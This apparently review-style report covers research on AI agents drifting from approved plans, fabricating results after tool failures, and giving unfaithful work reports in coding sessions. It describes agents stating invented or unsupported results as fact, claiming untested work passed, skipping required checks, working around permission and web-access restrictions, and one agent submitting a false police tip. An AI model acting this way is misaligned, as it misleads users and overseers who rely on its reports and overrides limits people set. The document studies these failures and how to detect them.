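The gains that Oota and colleagues report first, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, come from the last column. To get them, someone would have to know in advance which type works best for that model and those tasks. The models could not tell which type would work best, since their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

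Extra attempts also contributed to the search results, since the agent carried out more than three plans per task on average. To check this, the researchers ran the no-plan agent three times on each task and had the same judging model pick a result. This raised DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld to 52.6%, still far below the 91.8% it reached with search. On SWE-bench it scored 41.0%, slightly better than the 40.0% with search.

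The predefined type is the closest match to approving a plan and expecting the agent to carry it out, because it is the only type in which the steps cannot change after work begins. Its results were mixed. With it, DeepSeek-V4 scored 7.6 percentage points higher on ALFWorld than when given a plan as text, and about one point higher on SWE-bench and Mind2Web, but ten points lower on WebArena. Gemma-4 gained much more on ALFWorld, rising from 15.3% to 51.5%, and roughly doubled its success rate on SWE-bench. Most of the best results came from types that let the agent try several plans or divide the work among several workers, which are advantages separate from keeping to a plan.

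Enforcing the order of steps also does not ensure that the agent finishes them. With predefined plans on SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 completed about 30% of the planned steps within its action limit and completed the whole plan in 1% of runs.

Oota and colleagues also tested whether plans that look good are more likely to succeed. A judging model scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the available tools and the plan, which is roughly what a user has when approving one. The scores had almost no relation to whether the agent completed the task (no correlation was above 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. This is not a strong test of plan review, since most average scores were near the top of the scale and a user may notice things that a small judging model misses. But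 it suggests that when plans all look reasonable, reading them more closely may not reveal which will work.

### Why agents drift from a plan

Liu and colleagues suggest several causes, including a crowded context. As the run continues, error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate, and the plan becomes a small part of a long text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes the same problem. An agent told to run tests after every edit may stop doing so late in a long session, although the instruction is still in the prompt. The agent's builders added short reminders at relevant moments and found that it complied more often when these arrived as user messages than as system messages, which normally carry standing instructions.

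*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed formatting instructions less reliably when they also had a substantial task to do. Adding one sentence at the end of the prompt to remind the model to follow all the formatting instructions raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. The gain was largest where the instruction was furthest from the end of the response. Formatting is simpler than a work plan, but the result is consistent with the gains from reminders in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

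Even with the plan available, an agent may not follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a study of long conversations, notes that a model may recall a constraint correctly and still fail to apply it. A user who asks an agent mid-task what the plan was could therefore get the right answer from an agent that is no longer following it.

Another cause is that the agent decides step by step, and may respond to the latest result instead of following the plan. Oota and colleagues print an ALFWorld run in which the plan was to find a tomato, heat it and put it in the garbage can. The agent had the tomato in the microwave by the eighth command. Over the next twelve commands, it opened, closed, used and examined the microwave, took the tomato out and heated it again, but never went to the garbage can.

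An agent's earlier mistakes can make this worse, because they stay in the text it uses to choose its next action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, estimates that 48% of failures in a sample of ALFWorld runs resembled this pattern, as did 33% on a set of shopping tasks and 20% on a set of general research questions. The researchers based these estimates on reading the runs, and they caution that judging which steps were correct is partly subjective.

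Habits from training can also override a plan the model has just read. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases in order. When they moved patching ahead of reproduction, it mostly kept to the old order, and its order score fell from about 0.99 to about 0.75, the score for having one of four phases out of place. Much of its high compliance with the standard plan may therefore come from the plan matching what the model does anyway.

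The other three models tended to skip reproduction even though the plan included it. The Cursor user who complained about unfaithful plans also had an agent that went straight to the fix. This suggests that agents are least likely to follow a plan where it differs from the model's usual way of working. Those steps, such as using the bank's own rates for each day, are often ones the user added for a particular reason.

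### When leaving the plan helped

Some deviations improved the result. With no plan, the four models together fixed 96 bugs that they had failed to fix with the standard plan. Most of these fixes were due to chance, since an agent may fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard-plan runs three times and kept only the bugs with the same result every time. That left 31 cases: 16 for Devstral-small, 7 for DeepSeek-R1, and 4 each for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini.

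Liu and colleagues read these runs and found a consistent pattern. The plan required the model to reproduce the bug first, but it wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly patched the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. They warn that the model may have known the fix from its training data, in which case skipping the test would be a worse idea on an unfamiliar bug.

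The count of 31 probably still includes some luck. When the researchers removed only the validation phase and filtered the results the same way, they found 32 bugs that the models fixed only under that shorter plan. The agents had validated their patches in those runs anyway, so the missing phase can hardly explain the fixes, and the researchers suspect that chance played a part. The faulty tests are better evidence than the number of bugs that departing from a plan can help.

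Following a poor plan can also be worse than having none, as Liu and colleagues conclude from the plans with a phase missing. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught and improved. With no plan at all, it tended to validate anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did worse partly because, in 349 runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in a form the harness could not use. A user who approves a plan with no testing step may therefore discourage testing that the agent would have done unprompted.

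Adding sensible steps did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when told to run the existing tests first, apparently because the long test output drew it into problems with the test setup. Oota and colleagues found a similar effect on Mind2Web, where all three models completed slightly fewer tasks with a plan in the prompt than without one. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal during a run, for example to trigger a reminder, and advise against training agents to maximise it.

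### Applying the results to approved plans

No user approved the plans in these experiments. Liu and colleagues' plan was part of the agent's standing instructions, and in Oota and colleagues' study the agents wrote plans and carried them out without review. Approval could make a model follow a plan more closely, since the user consents just before the work begins. But approved plans are often long and specific, and agents followed long plans least closely. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger.

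The choice of models also limits what both experiments show. All four models in Liu and colleagues' study came out in 2025 or earlier, and one of them, Devstral-small, has only 24 billion parameters. Oota and colleagues used newer models, but chose small or fast versions. More capable models may follow plans better, or may have stronger default behaviors, so the percentages should not be applied to current coding tools. The difference between a plan in the prompt and a plan enforced by software is likely to last longer, because it depends on how the harness works.

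Both groups also measured the structure of the work, not the choice of method. If the invoice plan has three phases (fetch the rates, convert the amounts, write the file), the agent that used an average rate went through all of them in order and added nothing. The refused request still counts as fetching, because Liu and colleagues label an action by what it attempts. Coverage, order and fidelity are all 1, so the run gets a perfect compliance score even though the total in the file is wrong. Oota and colleagues' checker would probably pass the run too, since it matches actions to the planned steps without testing whether they worked.

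## Failed tools and blocked paths: when agents substitute and when they stop

Compliance scores do not show how an agent gets its result after a tool refuses a request. Researchers study this with *fault injection*, making a tool fail on purpose and recording how the agent responds.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and calling a web service. In each faulted run, software broke one chosen tool call. Every task had another route to the right answer, and for three of the nine kinds of fault, retrying the same call also worked half the time.

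The researchers made 2,100 faulted runs and compared each final answer with the known result. They classified each answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result) or fabricated (it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact).

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
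| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest when it fails.

The label "fabricated" here includes wrong answers that the agents didn't invent. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right answer was $48,750. Some of the other wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes that the agents would have made even with working tools.

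The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | A plausible reply, cut short or with altered numbers | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | An error after a wait | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
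| Network error | A message that the service is unavailable | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | A refusal from the web service | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Failed command | An error from a script | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | A message that the item does not exist | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | An error from the database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused their request outright, and fabricated most often when it returned only part of the data. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low for agents that actually received incomplete data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, some replies had only one row to begin with.

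In Kaynar and colleagues' data, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. This supports their conclusion that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation has other causes.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the main mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts damaged data as valid when it first receives it, doesn't retry the call or mention a problem, and bases its answer on the data. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulted call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

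Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated less often than agents that retried at most once (7.0% of runs versus 20.7%). The agents that retried three or more times failed honestly in 82.2% of runs.

However, retrying may not be what kept the agents honest. The low-retry group includes the runs with partial data, where the call appeared to succeed and the agent had no reason to retry. In runs with plain refusals, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Most of the difference between the groups is probably because an agent that retries has noticed a failure.

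Another test varied only the reply that agents received at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a statement that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% after partial data to zero after the statement that the data was unavailable, while the smallest model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

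Letting agents reason in writing before each action helped them catch bad data. Without that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%. It didn't help when the data was partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, probably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

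The researchers also tried using a second, stronger model to monitor the agent and code to compare its answer with the tool outputs. This cut fabrication to 10.8%, but only to 32.1% for partial data. The monitor started after an error appeared, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted. Even a check of the final figure would miss the problem if the agent had correctly summed incomplete rows.

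A model may fabricate a value even when the tool's output visibly lacks it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool that always failed. When the tool returned an error status, the model never invented a value or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, the model did one or the other in 45.3% of responses.

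Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED. Across all failure types, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model could evidently recognise most of these failures when it had to judge the retrieval and could report a failure instead of answering. This would probably help less with a cut-off sales table, because the remaining rows look normal.

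Plain refusals did lead to some fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. Their agents had other files and tools from which to assemble an answer, whereas Sethi and colleagues' model had only one tool and one value to find. The invoice agent is in a similar position to Kaynar and colleagues' agents, because many other exchange rates are available when the bank refuses its request.

### When a service wrongly returns nothing

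A service can also interpret a request incorrectly and return an empty result marked as a success. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this in commercial data services that agents use. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the seniority level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error in either case. An agent that searched for "vice_president" could conclude that there were no vice presidents to find.

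Li and colleagues ran 12 models through ordinary searches and recorded what they told the user. In 94 runs the service returned no records although matching ones existed:

- In 41%, the model told the user that there were no matches, or gave zero as the answer. In 28% of all the runs it did so without any reservation.
- In 12%, it invented a figure. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers" worked at US companies, from its own memory.
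- In 12%, it tried another search term before answering, but none of these attempts recovered any records.

Most answers contained some caveat. But a user told that there "may be no matches" knows less about the search than the agent does and still has to find out what went wrong. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose software they used to reach the services. Their sample includes only services available through that software.

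The agent can also weaken the request itself. One car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 cases and received 21 plausible listings. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade*. No tool has failed and the listings are real, but they come from a less specific search than the user asked for.

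### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

If silent ingestion fully explained the problem, warning the agent would mostly solve it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* by having agents count the records in a 400-record catalogue that met two or three conditions. The service mishandled the request and returned a believable wrong number.

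Their harness detected such errors by sending extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't should equal the total returned without the condition. If a service ignores the condition, it may return all 400 records for both queries, giving a sum of 800 instead of 400.

| Response to a failed check, seven open models | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
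| Warning to the agent | 70.1% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Harness withholds the number | 1.7% |

A warning alone hardly helped, although the agents registered it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. In an earlier version of the test, agents reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning.

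Allowing the agent to give no number made much more difference, but it was unreliable, with the share of wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Without a warning, a similar prompt had almost no effect. Withholding the number works more consistently because the agent no longer has it to report. But the user then usually gets no answer, because the harness stops a bad result without finding the right one.

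So an agent may fail to notice damage, or notice it and report the number anyway. The user can see the same number in both cases.

### Fabricated success after a run is lost

Long tasks give an early error more time to spread. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by agents that worked through a command line, using seven models and three harnesses. With drafts from an AI model to start from, two people marked three points in each run:

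- The *decisive error* is the mistake that eventually causes the failure.
- *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never makes a correct recovery.
- The *first visible sign* is the first output that reveals the problem.

The medians were about step 7 for the decisive error, step 12 for lock-in and step 16 for the first visible sign.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything, and the model assumed it had worked. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of lock-in, it had committed to the wrong folder, and it spent the next 16 steps writing pages there. At step 23 it tried to save the work to the repository and finally got an error saying that it was not in one.

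The agent could presumably still have moved the files at that point. Lock-in is a hindsight judgement about what the agent did, so it does not prove that recovery was impossible.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, claiming results or completion on false evidence. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was exactly at lock-in. They conclude that fabrication is a response to a lost run rather than the cause of the loss. The timing supports this, but the start of fabrication and lock-in are not independent measures. An agent that starts faking results has usually stopped looking for a correct solution, and that alone would lead an annotator to place lock-in at that point.

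Only 18% of agents gave up soon after lock-in, the point at which a run was lost. The others repaired the wrong problem, repeated a failed approach, ran pointless checks or claimed success. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one mistake. Agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before lock-in.

In another run, an agent that had to create a shared folder at a specified location made a substitution much like the one with the invoices. It ran two commands together, one to make the folder and one that used a program called sudo, and got a message that sudo did not exist. The second command would have run only if the first had succeeded, so the folder was probably already there. The agent concluded instead that it lacked permission, and eventually created the folder somewhere else. It then checked the permissions on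 the substitute, which were fine, and wrote that it had set up "the shared directory".

The 26% covers only failed runs. These runs date from May 2025 onwards and include models that developers have since replaced, so the figure is not a current failure rate.

### Working around a restriction

Whether an agent should work around a blocked path depends on why it is blocked. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on a file they could not read. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They counted this as recovery, but in a company, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, and an agent that changed its permissions would be overriding that decision.

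Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents crossing such limits on real systems. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and considers the real-world impact minimal.

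The submission of sensitive forms is a different category because the model went wrong without being blocked. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This is closer to fabrication than to substitution because the model entered invented content in a real form.

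Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic does not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. The cases therefore show that models do this outside artificial experiments, but not how often. Most came from evaluations, not from users who had approved a plan.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The suspension stops the agent externally, as Dip and colleagues' harness does when it withholds a number.

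### Three ways to reach 36,000 euros

Three different events could produce the same wrong total in the invoice file, and after any of them the agent might report, "I converted the three invoices; the total is 36,000 euros."

| Case | The bank's service | Where the 0.90 came from |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected fault | Ignores the dates and returns 0.90 three times | The bank's replies |
| Known substitution left unsaid | Refuses access | A monthly average from another website |
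| Fabricated result | Refuses access | No source; the agent makes it up and presents it as the bank's rate |

In the first case, the agent has followed the approved method and does not know that the data is wrong. Three identical rates on three different days might have made it suspicious, but the service reported no error. In the second, it has a real rate that does not meet the user's requirement. In the third, it has no data to support the number. Kaynar and colleagues would label all three answers fabricated. That label makes sense for measuring harm to the user, but it does not separate an honest mistake from a false claim.

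The cases can overlap. An agent might recall 0.90 from its training as a typical exchange rate, which is a kind of source, but the user can't check it. If the agent labelled the figure as a rough estimate from memory, this would be a disclosed change, and the user could reject it.

The action log and the tools' replies together usually show which case occurred. A refusal from a tool rules out the first case, and a reply containing the average rate points to the second. If no reply or calculation produced 0.90, the third is the most likely. None of this establishes *intent*, which here means that the agent knew about the failure and left it out to make the user believe something false.

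The wrong total is not evidence of intent, since all three cases produce it. A confident tone isn't either, because an agent that missed the fault would sound just as sure. Leaving the refusal out of the work report is weak evidence, because reports are often inaccurate or incomplete for other reasons, and the agent may have considered the refusal a minor detail. Even a refusal in the log proves only that the information was available. The agent may still have misread it, as the agent with the shared folder misread a message it had just received.

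The user can learn more from what the agent wrote before it acted. If it wrote "The bank refused, so I'll use an average", that is good evidence that it registered the failure. If it then reported using the bank's daily rates, it contradicted its own earlier text. This contradiction is much stronger evidence of deception than leaving the source out, though the agent could still have lost track of the refusal during a long task. Repeated cases would fit apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to pursue the appearance of success over the result itself.

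A better test is to run the task again with one thing changed. If the agent discloses the refusal once the user says that stopping is acceptable, pressure to produce a number was probably part of the cause. If it discloses the refusal only when told that someone will read the log, that suggests it was concealing the refusal.

Anthropic used this approach in a September 2026 assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents. It edited a transcript to make it clearer to the model that the setting was not a simulation. The model still took the harmful actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real damage, so not knowing that the setting was real could not fully explain them. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence of the actions. Because a model can knowingly cross a limit without concealing it, investigators need separate evidence that the model knew and that it hid what it did.

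## Real coding sessions: what the final report says after the plan is dropped

In a fault-injection experiment, the researchers choose the fault and know the right answer. In everyday work, the developer knows neither the fault nor the right answer, and may read only the agent's last message. Several research groups have therefore compared what agents did with what they told the developer, using recordings of real coding sessions.

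*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the public collection of coding sessions behind most of this work. Developers opt in by installing Entire.io, a logging tool that records their prompts, the agent's messages and its tool calls, and links each session to the code the developer commits (saves to the project's history). The collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. It covers only public projects, and the people who agree to publish their sessions are early adopters, so other users' sessions may look different.

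### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions, 83% of them from Claude Code. They compared each session's plan, action log and work report. They counted as the plan everything the agent said it would do, either in prose ("I'll read the config") or in a task-list tool, whether or not the developer had approved it.

Software then sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into one of six types: reading, writing, executing (such as running a command or a test), using the network, organising the work, and other. This turned each record into a sequence of types. To compare two sequences, the researchers found their longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of types that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps.

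In a toy session that illustrates the measures, a user asks an agent to fix the date format in an export function. The agent plans to read the code, run a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code and run the tests. With R for reading, E for executing and W for writing, the plan is R E W E. The agent then reads three files, edits the code, rereads it, edits it again, reads the documentation and edits that too, without running the script or the tests. The log is R R R W R W R W. The agent reports, "I reproduced the bug, fixed the export code and ran the tests", which is E W E.

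*Divergence* is the share of the plan that does not appear in the log in the planned order:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / steps in the plan

The longest series that the plan and the log share is R W, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Each claim can match at most one action. Here, only the claim about the fix matches an action, so omission is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

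The *repair index* compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / claims in the report − LCS(report, log) / claims in the report

All three claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the index is 3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan, and a negative value means that it is closer to the log. An accurate report of the same session would score quite differently:

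| Work report | Types | Omission | Repair index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I reproduced the bug, fixed the export code and ran the tests." | E W E | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| "I read the export code, changed the date format and updated the documentation." | R W W | 0.625 | −0.33 |

These types are coarse, so the measure can detect a skipped step but not one done in a worse way. As with the compliance scores in the bug-fixing experiments, the invoice job would get a perfect result (a divergence of zero), because a refused request to the bank still counts as using the network.

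### What the reports left out

Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This is mostly because the reports were short relative to the sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since four claims can match at most four actions, such a report would omit at least 55 of the 59 even if every claim were true.

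The method also compares the last message with the log of the whole session. Developers often make several requests in one session, and the last message may describe only the final request, so the figure is not a sign that agents conceal their work. It does show that a developer learns little about the process from the report alone. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

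Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files but never running the tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log showed file reads, writes and status checks, and no push command. The researchers do not treat these claims as pure fabrications, since the agent may have believed it had reached the state it described. But a developer who relied on the claim about the tests would probably not have run them.

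The study cannot establish how common such claims are, because a validation check failed. The researchers matched some claims to the log by fixed rules, such as looking for a file name. They used a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the log supported each of the remaining claims. They then judged 99 of those remaining claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
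|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the hand check agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement. The model was much too lenient, accepting 66 claims while the hand check accepted 36. Its overall figure of 35.3% of claims unsupported is therefore probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. The omission figure of 0.906 is more reliable. A lenient model counts too many actions as reported, so the true omission is likely to be higher.

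In a second check, the researchers tested how well the model picked out planned steps from the agent's prose. About 81% of the steps it extracted were in the text, and its combined score of 0.814 beat the threshold of 0.75 they had set beforehand. They report no similar check on how well the model extracted claims from work reports, although the repair index also depends on those claims.

### Reports that resemble the abandoned plan

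In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents abandoned 27.7% of planned steps on average. This figure is rough because the measure can both miss abandoned steps and count steps that were never planned. If an agent planned to run the tests but ran a text search instead, the measure would not count the step as abandoned. About a fifth of the extracted steps were never in the agent's text, and some of those will have been counted as abandoned. Average divergence was 0.357, and individual sessions ranged from 0 to 1.

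The median repair index was zero and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The typical report was closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, while reports from the sessions with the highest divergence mostly resembled the plan the agent dropped. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship.

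Part of this rise with divergence is built into the repair index. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index cannot be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the highest value the index can reach. Adjusting for length does not remove this effect.

The scoring method does not by itself produce the positive values at high divergence, though. A report that listed only what the agent did, in the order it did it, would score zero or below no matter how far the agent had strayed from its plan. Many reports scored above zero, which suggests that they matched the plan in places where the agent's work did not. Errors in extracting or sorting the claims could explain some of these scores, particularly because a typical report had only four claims.

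Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call this pattern narrative repair, but do not claim that agents intend to mislead. An agent might use the plan as an outline when it summarises, or its training might favour a tidy account. In either case, a developer who recognises the plan's steps in the report may take the match as confirmation. The match is least reliable when the agent has abandoned much of the plan.

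### Divergence did not predict later corrections

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written. The odds of such a correction were the same whether or not the agent kept to its plan (odds ratio 1.00). If departing from a plan usually led to worse work, developers should have had to correct more of it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.35, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

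As in the bug-fixing experiments, an agent that drops part of its plan may have found a better approach. If a tool warned developers about every departure from the plan, they would end up checking sessions that needed no more correction than the rest.

The result has two limits. First, divergence is a coarse measure and can hide a real link. If departures in method cause trouble but departures in the type of action do not, it would miss the harmful ones. Second, later correction is an imperfect sign of bad work, because developers correct only what they notice. Baumann and colleagues face the same difficulty. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of what it produced survived into commits, compared with 55.9% where the developer and the agent shared the writing. They point out that the agent may have produced better code in the first group, or that the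 developers may have looked less closely.

The length of the report was not much of a guide either. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions that later needed correction, a statistically significant difference, although the paper's abstract describes omission as unrelated to correction. But omission varied far more between sessions, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so a developer could not use the gap to tell which sessions would need correction.

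### Why one study found 37% and another 2%

Two other groups used SWE-chat to measure how often agents give a misleading account of their work, and their main figures differ widely. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing agents, found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions.

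The studies define "misleading" differently. Yang and colleagues count any claim about the work that the records contradict or do not support, including wrong numbers and faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now fourteen. Transluce counts cases where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. The agent must also have been able to give an accurate statement easily, which excludes cases where it had no way of knowing the truth.

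The two studies also examine different amounts of text. Yang and colleagues took one report from each sampled session. One researcher checked it against the log and another verified the result. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 read everything the agent wrote for the user during a session, including descriptions attached to code changes. A session counted if it contained at least one misleading claim, even if the agent later corrected it. Longer text gives an agent more chances to make such a claim, which should raise Transluce's figure.

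The greatest difference is severity. Transluce called a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live under a false report. It excluded honest mistakes, and a second model argued against each severe verdict before it could stand. Without the severity requirement, the rate is close to the other study's:

| Study | What counts | Unit | Share |
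|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | One report per session | 37.24% of 435 |
| Transluce, any severity | A message that would mislead a reasonable user | Whole session | 34.7% of 4,788 |
| Transluce, severe | The same, and flagrant or with serious consequences | Whole session | 1.8% of 4,788 |

Severity thus accounts for about 33 of the 35 percentage points between the headline figures. Chance alone could produce the remaining gap in a sample of 435. The two methods could still flag different sessions, with the effects of their different definitions and units partly cancelling out.

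Two examples in Transluce's instructions to its judging model illustrate the difference between a milder case and a more serious one. In the milder case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the link. The agent had some basis for the claim, because it had written the code for the link and the update had gone live, and the user could check by looking at the page.

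The severe example is close to the invoice case. A developer asked an agent to interview them for a plan and record their decisions in a file for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned no answer. After each call, the agent wrote down a choice the developer had supposedly made. It then saved the file and summarized the decisions as if the interview had worked. When the developer asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up.

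The same rules would give the three versions of the invoice case different verdicts. An agent that received the wrong rates from the bank, with no sign of an error, would not be overselling. Presenting an invented rate as the bank's would be severe overselling. An agent that knew about the refusal and used an average without saying so would also be overselling, but whether it was severe would depend on what the agent wrote and what the company did with the total.

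Neither percentage is a general rate for coding agents. Yang and colleagues say theirs describes only the sampled reports and doesn't estimate the rate for the whole collection. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the overselling rate was 5.7%, with 0.1% severe, so the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions Transluce judged used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced.

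Both studies also counted misleading accounts of any kind of work, whether or not the agent had departed from a plan. Transluce's second measure, "monitor evasion", is more closely related to plans. It covers agents that weaken or skip a required check without permission. Transluce found this in 14.7% of sessions, with 1.9% severe. One agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a set workflow, then decided, "This is a small, well-defined fix that doesn't need the full workflow machinery." Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user whose instructions included detailed review rules, while most other users had set fewer rules for an agent to break.

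### What the unfaithful claims are like

A report with one wrong claim may still be mostly accurate. Of the 162 unfaithful reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for FaithDetector, their automatic checker, imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

The researchers examined a different set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of errors agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims fell into more than one category.

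Many of these agents had done real work. One merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. The agent had replaced the test that mattered with an easier one, which wasn't enough to support its conclusion.

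Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking. They also cover only errors that someone caught, so they do not include the effects of a false report that a developer believed.

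### How many misleading reports users challenge

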